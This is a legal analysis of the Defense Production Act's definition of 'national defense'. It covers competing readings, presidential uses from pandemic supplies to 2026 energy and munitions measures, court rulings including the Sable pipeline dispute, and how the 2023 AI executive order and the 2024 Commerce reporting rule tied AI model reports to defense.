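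### How the Section 2 findings affect a doubtful case

Neenan and Nicastro describe the findings and statement of policy in Section 2 as guidance to the executive branch on why and how to use the Act's powers. These passages matter in court when the definition has two plausible readings.

The findings help most when they mention the subject in dispute. They would probably defeat an argument that the infrastructure phrase covers only terrorist attacks, because they refer to "natural or man-caused disasters" as well as terrorism, and separately to infrastructure under emergency conditions. The finding on renewable energy, which calls for relying on it "to the maximum extent possible", would weigh heavily against an argument that wind and solar power do not count as energy production. The blog post *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (Farber, 2026) is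 presumably based on this sort of passage. It also describes the Act as contemplating "fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government".

General findings are less useful. A government lawyer could cite the finding about the competitiveness of the whole economy to argue that whatever makes American industry more competitive is a "directly related activity", and so national defense. But then almost every business would qualify, and Congress would have had no reason to list energy or space. Another finding refers to supplies necessary for national defense "and the general economic well-being of the United States", which suggests Congress saw the two as different.

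The findings also suggest some restraint, since they refer to diverting materials and facilities from ordinary use when defense needs "cannot otherwise be satisfied in a timely fashion". Section 101(a) does not make this a condition of a priority order, so a company could cite that language only as evidence of what Congress expected.

### The narrow and broad readings

Mehra's narrow reading starts with the closed list and gives each undefined word its ordinary meaning. For "national security", which appears in the definition of critical infrastructure, Mehra uses common intuitions and legal dictionaries. *Black's Law Dictionary* defines it as the safety of a country and its governmental secrets, and the strength of its military. Mehra also relies on the Act's policy statement and structure, which focus on making sure critical goods are available.

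From this, Mehra concludes that the President cannot use the Act for supply problems that affect only one locality, group or industry, unless those problems have wider national effects related to defense. Shortages of goods with ready substitutes would usually fail this test. Mehra also objects to using the Act to plan for pandemics that have not yet emerged.

The best argument for this reading is that a list introduced by "means" must exclude something. If "protection" covered every precaution and "directly related" covered every economic link, Congress would not have needed to add purposes one at a time over several decades. Courts may also be reluctant to find such broad power over private business in vague wording.

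But some of Mehra's limits are hard to find in the text. Congress listed energy, a single industry, by name. A disaster under Title VI can be local. Stockpiling, preparedness and protection all concern future events, and Section 101(d) requires agencies to write rules for using Title I under "both emergency and nonemergency conditions". The dictionary definition also matters little where Congress expressly extended "national security" to economic security and public health.

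Mehra quotes a warning that courts should require the strongest evidence before concluding that Congress defined a term contrary to its ordinary meaning. The warning comes from Justice Scalia's dissent in a 1995 endangered species case, where the majority accepted a broad reading. In any case, the Act provides strong evidence, since its definition covers hurricane preparation and power plants, which few people would call national defense.

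Neenan and Nicastro read the definition more broadly, as extending to domestic preparedness for, response to and recovery from "hazards, terrorist attacks, and other national emergencies". The main argument for this reading is that Congress defined the term itself, and a definition replaces ordinary meaning. Congress also used very broad language, including "any" systems and assets, and let the President decide which contracts are "appropriate".

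The phrase "other national emergencies" is too broad, though, because the list has no such item. A banking panic might well be a national emergency, but the government would have to connect it to something like the protection of payment systems.

The broad reading is better on which subjects the definition covers, because Congress named them. The narrow reading is more convincing on how close the connection to those subjects must be, and it rightly excludes general economic benefit as a purpose. Most disputes will probably be about that connection.

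### Example: a factory that makes large power transformers

Large power transformers raise and lower voltage on the transmission grid. Suppose the Department of Energy wants a factory to fill an order for spare transformers before its other work, so that utilities can replace units damaged by storms or sabotage.

The simplest justification is infrastructure protection and restoration. The grid is a physical system, and losing it would debilitate the country. Spare transformers would help restore it, so the order would promote the national defense under Section 101(a). Even Mehra gives power grids as an example of what national security covers.

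The department could also rely on the energy item, although transformers carry electricity rather than produce it. Building a substation can fairly naturally be read as energy construction, and supplying transformers to a new power plant is at least directly related to energy production. If the government kept the spares in reserve, it could call this stockpiling. Replacing damaged units after a hurricane could be an emergency repair to a vital utility under title VI, even if the substation served only one town and was not vital to the whole United States.

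The factory's other orders would not automatically qualify. If a casino ordered the same model of transformer for a new resort, the government could not prioritize that order merely because transformers matter to the grid. It would need to show how the casino's order served one of the listed purposes.

Financial help would be harder to justify than a priority order. A loan under Title III would require both a shortfall in something essential to the national defense and money from Congress. The factory should easily fit the linked definitions, since transformers are products and therefore materials.

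### Example: a maker of video games

Now suppose a studio makes a popular online game. Selling entertainment to the public is not on the list. Even if millions of people play the game, its servers are not critical infrastructure, because their failure would not debilitate the economy or public health. The studio's exports may help American competitiveness, but the list excludes that kind of general economic benefit.

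The answer changes if the Army wants the studio to build a training simulator. That would be military production, or at least directly related to it, and the government could require the studio to put the simulator ahead of its next game. Section 101(a) lets the President require "any person he finds to be capable" of doing the work to accept the order, even if the studio has never worked for the military. The game would remain outside the definition, although its release might be delayed.

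The Act could also affect the studio without the studio doing any defense work. If the military needed scarce graphics chips, the President could allocate them to defense programs and leave the studio waiting. The allocation would have to be for national defense, but the companies that lost chips would not need any connection to defense.

Section 705 might reach the studio as well. If officials were studying the country's capacity to build military simulators, they could ask about the studio's engineers and software, because a company can belong to the industrial base if it "would be reasonably expected to provide" what defense requires. Questions about how the game affects teenagers' sleep would be much harder to justify, because the answers would not help officials judge that capacity.

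## How have presidents and courts read the definition in practice?

No court appears to have decided what "national defense" covers in the Defense Production Act, and presidents have seldom explained how a particular use fits the definition in Section 702. The evidence is mostly what presidents did, usually without anyone challenging them on this point. The table lists the main uses since 2020 that tested the definition, and one for munitions that did not. The fourth column gives the part of the definition that fits each use best, because presidents rarely named the part they relied on.

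| Date | Use | Power | Closest part of the definition | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 on | Ventilators, vaccines, medical supplies | Titles I and III | Emergency preparedness | Too slow |
| April 2020 | Meat and poultry plants | Title I, never exercised | Infrastructure protection | Danger to workers |
| May 2022 | Infant formula ingredients | Title I | Infrastructure protection, at a stretch | Far from defense |
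| June 2022 | Clean-energy equipment | Title III | Energy production | Climate policy under a defense law |
| March 2025 | Minerals | Title III | Military production, stockpiling | Distorts markets |
| March 2026 | Offshore oil in California | Title I | Energy production | Overrides state law |
| April 2026 | Gas, oil, coal, power grid | Title III | Energy production | Aimed at consumer prices |
| June 2026 | Munitions | Section 708 | Military production | Little dispute |
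| October 2026 | Refinery, gas pipeline, power lines | Title III | Energy production | Favors political allies |

### Emergencies at home, 2020 to 2022

During the pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I to give vaccine-related contracts priority and Title III to pay makers of medical supplies to expand, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of this probably fell under the part of the definition that covers emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, which includes responding to an emergency already under way.

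Executive Order 13917 of April 28, 2020 gave the Secretary of Agriculture the President's Title I powers so that meat and poultry plants would keep operating while the virus spread among their workers. In the order, President Trump described plant closures as a threat to critical infrastructure, which is closer than presidents usually come to naming a part of the definition.

But officials were using that phrase very loosely. A Homeland Security agency had listed critical industries to advise state and local governments. In *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), a case about infections at Tyson's plants, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit noted that the list included banks, hotels, dentists and auto-repair shops. A hotel would not meet Section 702's test for critical infrastructure, though the national meat supply might.

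In May 2022, after a recall and the closure of an Abbott factory in Michigan left shops short of infant formula, President Biden used Title I to put formula makers first in line for ingredients. Nothing in the definition fits this easily. The best argument that it applies is probably that the formula supply was critical infrastructure, since a few factories made most of it and the loss of one put infants' health at risk across the country. On Mehra's narrow reading, the shortage would probably fall outside the Act, because it affected one group of consumers and had no wider effect on defense. The formula makers had no reason to object, since they wanted the ingredients.

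A few weeks later, President Biden determined under Title III that clean-energy equipment including solar panel parts, transformers, heat pumps and insulation was essential to the national defense. Congress then provided $500 million for the Defense Production Act through the Inflation Reduction Act. Solar panels produce energy, so a program to make them falls within the 1992 wording, but insulation only saves energy and would have to count as an activity "directly related" to producing energy.

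### Minerals, energy and munitions, 2025 and 2026

President Trump's March 2025 order on minerals invoked Title III, with the stated aim of strengthening national security by raising domestic production. The definition does not list minerals, but weapons makers need many of them and the government stockpiles some. The order also covered copper, gold and potash. Farmers use most potash as fertilizer, so it is harder to connect to any program in the definition.

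On April 20, 2026, the President signed five determinations under Section 303, on grid equipment, large energy infrastructure, natural gas, coal and petroleum (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *President Trump Invokes War Powers*, 2026). He found that petroleum capacity is "central to United States defense readiness" because petroleum fuels the armed forces, industry and "crucial infrastructure" (White House, *Presidential Determination No. 2026-11*, 2026). He based the natural gas determination on sustaining American defense operations and securing the energy supplies of allies (White House, *Presidential Determination No. 2026-12*, 2026).

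He did not mention Section 702 in either document, although its reference to energy offered him an easier argument. He may have stressed military need because Section 303 also requires that the item be "essential" to the national defense, and oil would not meet that requirement just by being a form of energy.

In both determinations, the President made the three findings that Section 303 normally requires, then waived the requirement to make them. He based the waiver on the energy emergency he had declared in January 2025 and a shortfall that would "severely impair national defense capability". A court that rejected the findings would still have to address the waiver. The waiver also seems to lift the rule, described by the Congressional Research Service, that spending above $50 million under Section 303 needs an act of Congress.

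Critics can reasonably suspect that the real aim was lower prices. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Invokes Wartime Powers to Fund New Energy Projects* (2026) reported that the President was under pressure over oil, gasoline and electricity costs when he signed. Analysts and trade groups interviewed for S&P Global's *Impact of Trump's Defense Production Act move to boost energy supplies uncertain* (2026) thought legal challenges were possible and an effect on the oil and gas sector unlikely.

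The spending that followed gave critics further grounds for objection. In October 2026 the Energy Department announced $42 million for the Constitution Pipeline, which would carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York, and up to $50 million for power transmission in Virginia and West Virginia. Vice President Vance announced that the administration would use the Act to expand a refinery in Tyler, Texas, and argued that more fuel would cut transportation costs and help supply the military. Republicans faced competitive races in New York, Virginia and Texas, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

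Political motive does not settle the legal question, though, because a gas pipeline is directly related to energy production whatever the motive for supporting it. In the April determination on gas, the President used the Section 303 phrase "industrial resources, materials, or critical technology items". Roll Call describes the determination as labeling pipelines "critical infrastructure", but the President did not rely on the infrastructure part of the definition there.

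The munitions memorandum of June 11, 2026 did not need such an argument, because military production is the first item on the definition's list. According to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026), the President found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs" and authorized the defense secretary to seek voluntary agreements with industry. He cited limited production capacity and fragile supply chains. Solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems are among the parts in shortest supply. Any objection would more likely concern competition among weapons makers than the definition.

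### How often was the ground military?

Of the nine uses in the table, only the munitions memorandum is based on military need alone. President Trump mixed military and civilian reasons for the 2026 energy measures, and the reasons for the four uses between 2020 and 2022 were mainly civilian.

Counting orders or dollars gives a very different answer, since the Defense Department places by far the most rated orders. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 includes about $30.4 billion for the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service, with $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. The $30.4 billion is more than twice what Congress has appropriated for the Act since fiscal 2020. Most everyday uses of the Act therefore raise no question about the definition.

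No president appears to have explained which item on Section 702's list covers a disputed use. The Act does not require such an explanation, even in the findings under Section 303. This reasoning is more likely to appear in the secretaries' written determinations under Executive Order 13603.

### The order to restart an oil pipeline

The most detailed official reasoning about a disputed use comes from government lawyers. Sable Offshore, a Texas company, operates the Santa Ynez Unit, a large oilfield in federal waters off California. Its pipelines had been out of use since a spill in 2015, and Sable complained that state agencies were preventing a restart. In December 2025 the company asked the Energy Secretary to order Sable to operate the field and the pipelines, so that the order would displace state law.

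The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, approved the idea in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026), dated March 3. Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued the order on March 13 to "address supply disruption risks", as quoted in Goldberg Segalla's *California State Energy Permitting in Question* (2026). NOTUS, a news site, called the plan an unprecedented use of emergency power.

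The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the President can allocate oil, its production and transport, and pipelines under Title I, because the Act's definitions cover them as "materials", "services" and "facilities". Since "services" include production, the Office also read the power to allocate services as a power to make a company produce, even though "allocate" might seem to mean sharing out goods that already exist.

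To connect oil with national defense, the Office cited Congress's finding in Section 2 that energy supplies are needed for defense preparedness. It also cited Section 101(c), the 1975 energy provision, which does not depend on the definition.

The Office called the Act "the Nation's necessity defense to state law". The comparison makes the power sound more familiar than it is. In ordinary law, necessity can excuse someone who trespasses to prevent a disaster, and a court decides whether the necessity was real. The Office would leave that decision to the President and argued that judges probably could not review it.

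### What courts have decided

The leading older case is the Fifth Circuit's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976). Eastern had ordered nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft in the 1960s, and 90 of them arrived a combined 7,426 days late. Douglas, which had since merged into McDonnell Douglas, blamed the Vietnam War. Officials had pressed suppliers of engines and landing gear to fill military orders first, often without issuing formal orders under the Act. The trial judge told the jury that only formal orders could excuse a delay, and Eastern won a judgment of about $24.5 million.

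The appeals court reversed and ordered a new trial. It held that the Act lets officials seek priority informally, in writing or in conversation. It also held that both the contracts' delay clause and Section 707, the Act's shield from liability, excused the manufacturer for any delay this policy had caused.

Judge Ainsworth wrote that Congress meant to give the executive branch "great flexibility in molding its priorities policies", a line the Office of Legal Counsel quoted in 2026. But that flexibility concerned how officials ask for priority. The requests were for wartime military orders, so their purpose was not in dispute, and the court did not decide how far the Act reaches beyond the military.

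Since the Korean War, the government had given airliner production the same general priority rating as military aircraft because airliners were important to both the economy and defense. The 1953 definition then in force did not mention civilian aviation, so officials must have thought airliners were close enough to the military programs it covered. The Fifth Circuit described the rating as "an instrument of national defense policy" for the executive to use at its discretion, but did not consider whether the definition allowed such a rating for airliners.

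*Glenn* came closer to a civilian use but did not decide the question either. Employees at two Tyson facilities in Texas caught COVID-19 in early 2020, and some died. Workers and their families sued in state court, and Tyson tried to move the suits to federal court under a law that protects people "acting under" a federal officer. The Fifth Circuit held in July 2022 that Tyson had not been acting under one. Executive Order 13917 "had no immediate legal effect" because it only passed the President's power to the Agriculture Secretary, who never used it. The department only sent letters encouraging plants to follow health guidance.

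The court therefore did not decide whether meat processing can be national defense, or what protection Tyson would have had under a real order. The Fifth Circuit (2022) applied the same ruling that December to a suit against another meat company, Swift Beef. The Supreme Court declined to hear Tyson's appeal in February 2023 (SCOTUSblog, *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Glenn*, 2023), but that refusal sets no precedent.

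Two trial courts had gone further. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, a federal court in Texas held in 2022 that the allocation power let the President require meat plants to stay open and override state injury law. A court in Tennessee had ruled similarly in 2021. These courts came closest to approving a civilian use that is not on the list. However, they seem to have assumed that a binding federal order existed, and the court in *Glenn* rejected that assumption.

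Courts have disagreed about the Sable order. On April 17, 2026, Judge Donna Geck of the Santa Barbara Superior Court refused to lift an injunction on the pipeline restart, ruling that Secretary Wright's order did not require her to do so (Baustin, 2026, *California judge restricts offshore oil company despite Trump administration intervention*). Her ruling was the first to reject Sable's claim that the order let it sidestep state law, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Sable Offshore's Federal Defense Falls Flat in Santa Barbara Court* (2026).

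California also sued in federal court and argued that the Act "contains no provision indicating that it displaces judicial power or state power" (Mealey's *California*, 2026). On August 19, U.S. District Judge Stephen Wilson ruled mostly for the federal government. He denied the state a preliminary injunction (Mealey's *Federal Judge Denies California's Injunction Request, Allows Pipeline To Operate*, 2026) and found that the President had not exceeded his authority (Columbia Gorge News). Wilson wrote that the Act gives the President "substantial discretionary power to compel private industry" (quoted by the blog Bud's Offshore Energy).

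Wilson ruled partly in Sable's favor, changing a 2020 consent decree so that a federal pipeline agency replaced the state fire marshal as the main overseer of the restart. But he ruled that Sable had broken the decree by restarting parts of the system without state approval, and fined the company $1.45 million, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge backs federal authority over Sable pipeline but fines company $1.45M* (2026).

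Wilson's ruling supports the view that an order under the Act can override state law. It is weaker evidence about the limits of "national defense", because Congress named energy production in the definition and gave the President a separate energy power in Section 101(c). The ruling also came early in the case, as a denial of a preliminary injunction. Goldberg (2026), in *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*, expected it to embolden the federal government but not to settle the matter.

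### Why few companies sue

Companies usually cooperate before the government has to order anything. President Trump tweeted in 2020 that he had not needed the Act "because no one has said NO!" Congress expected this in 1950, when the Secretary of Commerce testified that officials would try voluntary methods first and keep the mandatory powers as a "big stick". During the Vietnam War, officials told individual firms that resisting an informal request would bring a formal directive. The president of Menasco, which made landing gear, testified that putting military orders first was against his company's economic interest but that he saw no way to avoid it.

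Companies receive money under Title III, so they have no reason to complain. Sable wanted an order. Those with a motive to challenge the definition are often outsiders, such as a state government or a customer whose delivery is late. Eastern was such a customer, but it sued its supplier for breach of contract rather than suing the government.

Section 707 gives companies another reason to obey an order under the Act, because it protects them from damages or penalties for acts that result from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A company that refuses a doubtful order risks prosecution under Title I.

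In 1988 a federal court in Texas held that the shield did not protect a contractor running an Air Force plant from Clean Air Act penalties, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. General Dynamics Corp* (1988). The judge reasoned that courts must read the two federal laws so that both have effect. That reasoning is less helpful to a state enforcing its own law, because valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law.

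A company that did sue would face judges reluctant to second-guess the President on security. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a finding of necessity under Title I is "likely immune from judicial review" in ordinary challenges to agency action. It compares Title I's use of "deem" to the wording of a law that let the CIA director fire employees whenever he "shall deem" it advisable. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the CIA law's wording left courts no standard to apply. The President's own acts are not subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing agencies, though courts can review them for constitutionality.

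This argument is persuasive about whether an order is necessary or appropriate, but less so about what "national defense" means. Section 702 gives judges a standard to apply, and the Office itself cites the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which requires courts to find the best reading of a statute themselves. Still, a judge might independently decide what "infrastructure protection" means but accept the President's factual claim that an order would achieve it.

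### Does long practice show what the words mean?

Courts sometimes treat how officials have applied a law as evidence of its meaning. The Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that an executive interpretation deserves particular respect if officials adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and have kept to it since. Most of the disputed uses of the Act don't qualify because they date from 2020 or later, and Congress last changed the definition in 2009. The priority rating for airliners is older, but officials adopted it under a definition that Congress has since rewritten.

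The case for flexible use is stronger when it rests on the text and on what Congress has done. The Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive think tank, notes that the Act is not limited to wartime or military operations, and that its definition of national defense includes energy. The Office of Legal Counsel, working for an administration with very different energy policies, cited its own 1982 view that the Act "is not an 'emergency' statute". Presidents of both parties have also determined that transformers were essential to the national defense, Biden in 2022 and Trump in 2026.

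Congress has mostly accepted how presidents have used the Act. It has renewed the Act repeatedly since the pandemic, and the Congressional Research Service describes its attitude as generally supportive. The best evidence is the $10 billion it provided for pandemic use in 2021, because lawmakers knew how the Act was being used and funded more of that use.

The $1 billion that Congress provided in 2025 is much weaker evidence of what "national defense" means. The Energy Department describes the money as meant for energy projects critical to national security, but according to Roll Call, Republicans on the relevant committees wrote no such direction into the law to avoid breaking budget rules.

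Critics such as Grabow see the same history as drift. Taxpayers for Common Sense, which is milder, describes an emergency measure that became a continually renewed framework for subsidizing industry, in response to "an increasingly broad range of perceived national defense needs". It says that questions about when and how to use these powers have also grown.

This criticism is fair as a policy judgment, and it also weakens the legal argument that relies on past practice. If presidents choose projects for other reasons and add the words "national defense" afterwards, their choices are weak evidence of what the words mean. So is the absence of court rulings against presidents, since the companies most affected had little reason to sue.

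Past practice probably counts most where Congress knowingly funded a use of the Act, as it did in the pandemic. It adds little for oil and gas, because the text already covers them. The definition fits infant formula worst, and the precedent there is a single episode under one president.

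## How did the 2023 executive order and the 2024 proposed rule tie AI to national defense?

In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to have the Commerce Department require developers of the largest AI models to report on their work, including their safety tests. He did not use the act to place orders, buy anything or provide funding. In its 2024 proposal for a permanent reporting rule, the department linked these reports to national defense mainly through military production. It argued that weapons makers and other defense suppliers would need AI models that were available, reliable and secure. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, and no court appears to have ruled on the argument.

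### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or had shown an intent to, would have to report on an ongoing basis on:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that determine what a trained model does), and how they protected them
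- results of red-teaming, and what they had done to improve those results or meet other safety objectives

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run for four dangers: making biological weapons easier for non-state groups to get, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

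Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how much computing power it had.

President Biden left the exact thresholds to the Commerce Secretary but set interim ones. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations), or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The cluster rule applied to machines in one data center that were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

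The larger training threshold is 10²⁶ calculations. A cluster at the reporting threshold would need about 12 days to do that many at its theoretical maximum speed, and longer in practice. In September 2024 the department judged that the training threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so it was aimed at future models.

### The legal theory in the order

Acting "in accordance with" the Act, President Biden ordered the reports to "ensure and verify the continuous availability" of AI that was safe, reliable and effective, "including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". He did not cite Section 702 or name the provision that let him demand the reports, though the department later relied on Section 705.

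The Act usually deals with "availability." The order stretches that idea to cover safety by treating an unsafe or unreliable model as one the country cannot count on having. The government wanted reports rather than purchases because it sought to "verify" that availability.

The phrase "including for" implies that the reports would also serve purposes other than national defense and infrastructure, which is broader than the Act allows. Section 705 covers only information needed to administer the Act, and the Act's powers serve national defense. The drafters probably intended the words "in accordance with" the Act to impose that limit.

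The order did not declare an emergency for these reports. By contrast, Section 4.2(c), which required cloud computing companies to report on foreign customers training large models, relied on a separate law on international economic emergencies and on a cyber emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015.

### Dual-use models and critical infrastructure

The order's drafters seem to have taken part of their definition of a dual-use foundation model from the definition of critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 counterterrorism law. That definition covers harm to security, the national economy, and public health or safety, "or any combination of those matters", and the order repeats the list word for word. The Defense Production Act's own definition of critical infrastructure is very similar.

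| Element | Critical infrastructure in the Act | Dual-use foundation model in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "any systems and assets, whether physical or cyber-based" | An AI model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabeled data), with at least tens of billions of parameters and many uses |
| Importance | "so vital to the United States" | No equivalent |
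| Cause of harm | "degradation or destruction" | "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks |
| Degree of harm | "a debilitating impact" | "a serious risk" |
| What suffers | National security, including economic security and public health or safety | Security, economic security, public health or safety |
| Examples | None | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful automated cyberattacks; evading human control |
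| Potential cases | None | Models that someone could easily modify to perform such tasks, and models with safeguards against misuse |

The harms on the two lists are nearly the same, but they have opposite causes. The country is harmed when the power grid stops working, whereas a dual-use model endangers the country by working well for someone who misuses it. A model could meet the order's definition before anyone outside the company had used it, when losing it would have little effect on the country.

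Meeting the order's definition therefore does not make a model critical infrastructure under the Act. The definition is more useful for identifying models that could threaten infrastructure, particularly through cyberattacks. That threat would support the order's reference to "protection of critical infrastructure" if the Act lets the government protect infrastructure by questioning companies whose products others might use to attack it.

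The example of a model evading human control has no equivalent in the Defense Production Act. To be covered, it would have to count as a threat to infrastructure or as a hazard the government was preparing for under the Stafford Act.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls and surveys of defense-related industries, ran the survey. The bureau had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994, according to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), a post for the Institute for Law & AI.

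In July 2024 Thea Kendler, the department's assistant secretary for export administration, told senators that the bureau's surveys under the Act were "highly confidential and bespoke". She said they informed its "use of export controls" and other national security work, according to the record of the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026). Kendler was speaking about surveys in general, but her remark shows that information gathered under the Act could influence decisions under a different law.

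The bureau proposed a permanent system on September 11, 2024, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Anyone planning a covered training run or cluster in the next six months would have to email the bureau each quarter. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. After its last covered activity, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

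The proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in one data center. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that responding would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

The duty to notify depended only on computing power. A company training a very large model to forecast the weather would have to notify the bureau, even if the model posed none of the risks in the definition. The bureau then had to ask about training, weights, red-teaming and other safety information, but it could ask about other things too. Bullock, who supported the rule, thought this gave the bureau "extremely broad and flexible information-gathering capabilities".

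### How the bureau linked developers to defense

The bureau began with the Act's general purpose of ensuring that American industry can supply the national defense. It quoted the first sentence of the Section 702 definition but not the second, which covers emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure, although the President had mentioned infrastructure in his order. It also cited Congress's finding that American industry's competitiveness affects its ability to support the national defense.

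Its argument then went as follows:

1. Industries essential to the national defense already use AI. It makes aircraft and missile launchers more accurate, helps satellites and radar pick out signals, and helps security software detect cyberattacks.
2. Dual-use foundation models could improve these products further, for example by helping them respond to unexpected signals.
3. Defense companies must therefore be able to build these models into their products, especially since other countries are trying to do the same.
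4. The government must be ready to make sure that defense companies can get American models.
5. To do this, it needs to know which companies are developing such models or have the hardware to, and what the models are like. It can then decide whether to stimulate development.

This is a fairly conventional argument for an industry survey, and it gives good reason to ask about production. The second step is a forecast. The bureau's evidence of current military use consisted mostly of company announcements about specialized systems, such as AI that flew a jet drone, and the bureau wrote only that general-purpose models "could" add to this.

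The bureau also left out the Act's definition of the domestic industrial base, which would have helped its case. That definition includes likely future suppliers, so a developer could fit it before selling anything to the military.

### Why the bureau wanted safety results

The bureau could use production data to see whether enough models existed, but it also wanted to know whether defense companies could rely on them. A product containing a model might behave unpredictably and cause an accident, which matters most in military uses where mistakes can kill people. The bureau therefore wanted to know how developers trained their models to respond to different inputs and how they tested them.

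The 2024 proposed rule gave a similar reason for asking about cybersecurity. Hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model, so the government would need to know which models were secure enough to use in defense products.

By this reasoning, safety is part of a product's quality. A government that buys steel for submarines has an interest in how the mill tests it, and it has the same interest in how developers test AI models that defense companies might use.

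The bureau's other reason was that foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use the models against the United States, for instance to develop weapons. It therefore wanted red-team results on biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication. This reason has a weaker link to the defense industrial base, because a model can help an attacker even if no defense company uses it. The bureau argued that the results would show whether the government needed to invest in the defense industrial base, either to counteract a dangerous capability or to ensure that safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.

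In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security went further and called the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". The proposed rule set no such standards, but the statement gave some support to critics who suspected that the reports were a first step toward regulating models.

### Objections in Congress

Republicans objected to the use of the Act soon after the order, but few discussed the wording of Section 702. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, came fairly close to doing so at a hearing in December 2023. According to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), she called the range of risks covered by the order very broad and said it "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan of the Commerce Department replied that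 it was "really just an information gathering exercise".

Khan was right that the order gave the department no power to approve or block a model. The objection about the breadth of the risks is also weaker than it seems, because the Act's definition of critical infrastructure refers to economic security and public health.

Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota made a different objection, telling Politico that there was "not a national emergency" on AI (*Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*, 2024), but neither the definition nor Section 705 requires one.

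In February 2024, 20 state attorneys general wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". Representative Nancy Mace cited their letter the next month at the House Oversight Committee hearing *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) and asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?"

Chilson (2024), a witness at that hearing, made the argument in more detail in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, written testimony for the Abundance Institute. Chilson argued that the only national security risk the Act addresses is a threat to industry's ability to supply what national defense and disaster recovery need. The order did not mention such a threat, and it described AI capabilities as advancing rapidly. Chilson added that industry surveys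 usually help the government decide where to expand production under Title III, while the order was more likely to discourage production.

In its proposal six months later, the bureau gave a partial answer by explaining what defense companies might lack and how the reports could lead to support for developers. It did not show that there was a shortage, but Section 705 allows studies of what industry can do, and an agency does not need to know the result before it starts one.

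Democrats at the hearing mostly defended the order on other grounds. Representative Gerald Connolly argued that the President had to act on AI because Congress was failing to. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the minority's witness, also said that the President had invoked the Act in the absence of congressional action. Congress's failure to pass one statute does not give a president more power under another, though the argument may be a good political defense.

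### Public comments and the debate over the definition

Most companies and trade groups that commented on the proposed rule did not dispute that it served national defense. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, accepted the bureau's role under the Act but objected to quarterly reporting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for clearer rules and strict confidentiality. According to Bullock, the AI developer Anthropic wanted reporting twice a year and more time to answer questions.

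OpenAI's comment was more relevant to the definition. Bullock reports that OpenAI asked the bureau to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it only for the order's stated purpose, the availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. These limits would have given developers some protection against open-ended questions, though the order's purpose is broader than national defense.

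Some supporters used the bureau's own reasoning. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, wrote that reporting would help the government and military "confidently adopt this technology". *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, proposed wider reporting and a confidential way for workers at AI companies to share information "vital to the national defense".

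The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, asked the bureau to withdraw the rule. It argued that AI was not an emergency and that the administration had a history of using the Act for purposes unrelated to defense. Bullock replied that the Act defines national defense very broadly, including critical infrastructure protection and other non-military purposes, and that presidents of both parties had used it this way for decades. He thought it would be "much harder" to argue that the rule was illegal than that it was bad policy.

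Bullock's reply relies partly on infrastructure protection, which the bureau left out when it quoted the definition. Two precedents he cites also don't show that safety reports from software developers qualify. One is natural gas for California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis, but the definition explicitly includes energy. The other is the blocking of Chinese takeovers of semiconductor companies, which comes under a part of the Act with its own national security test.

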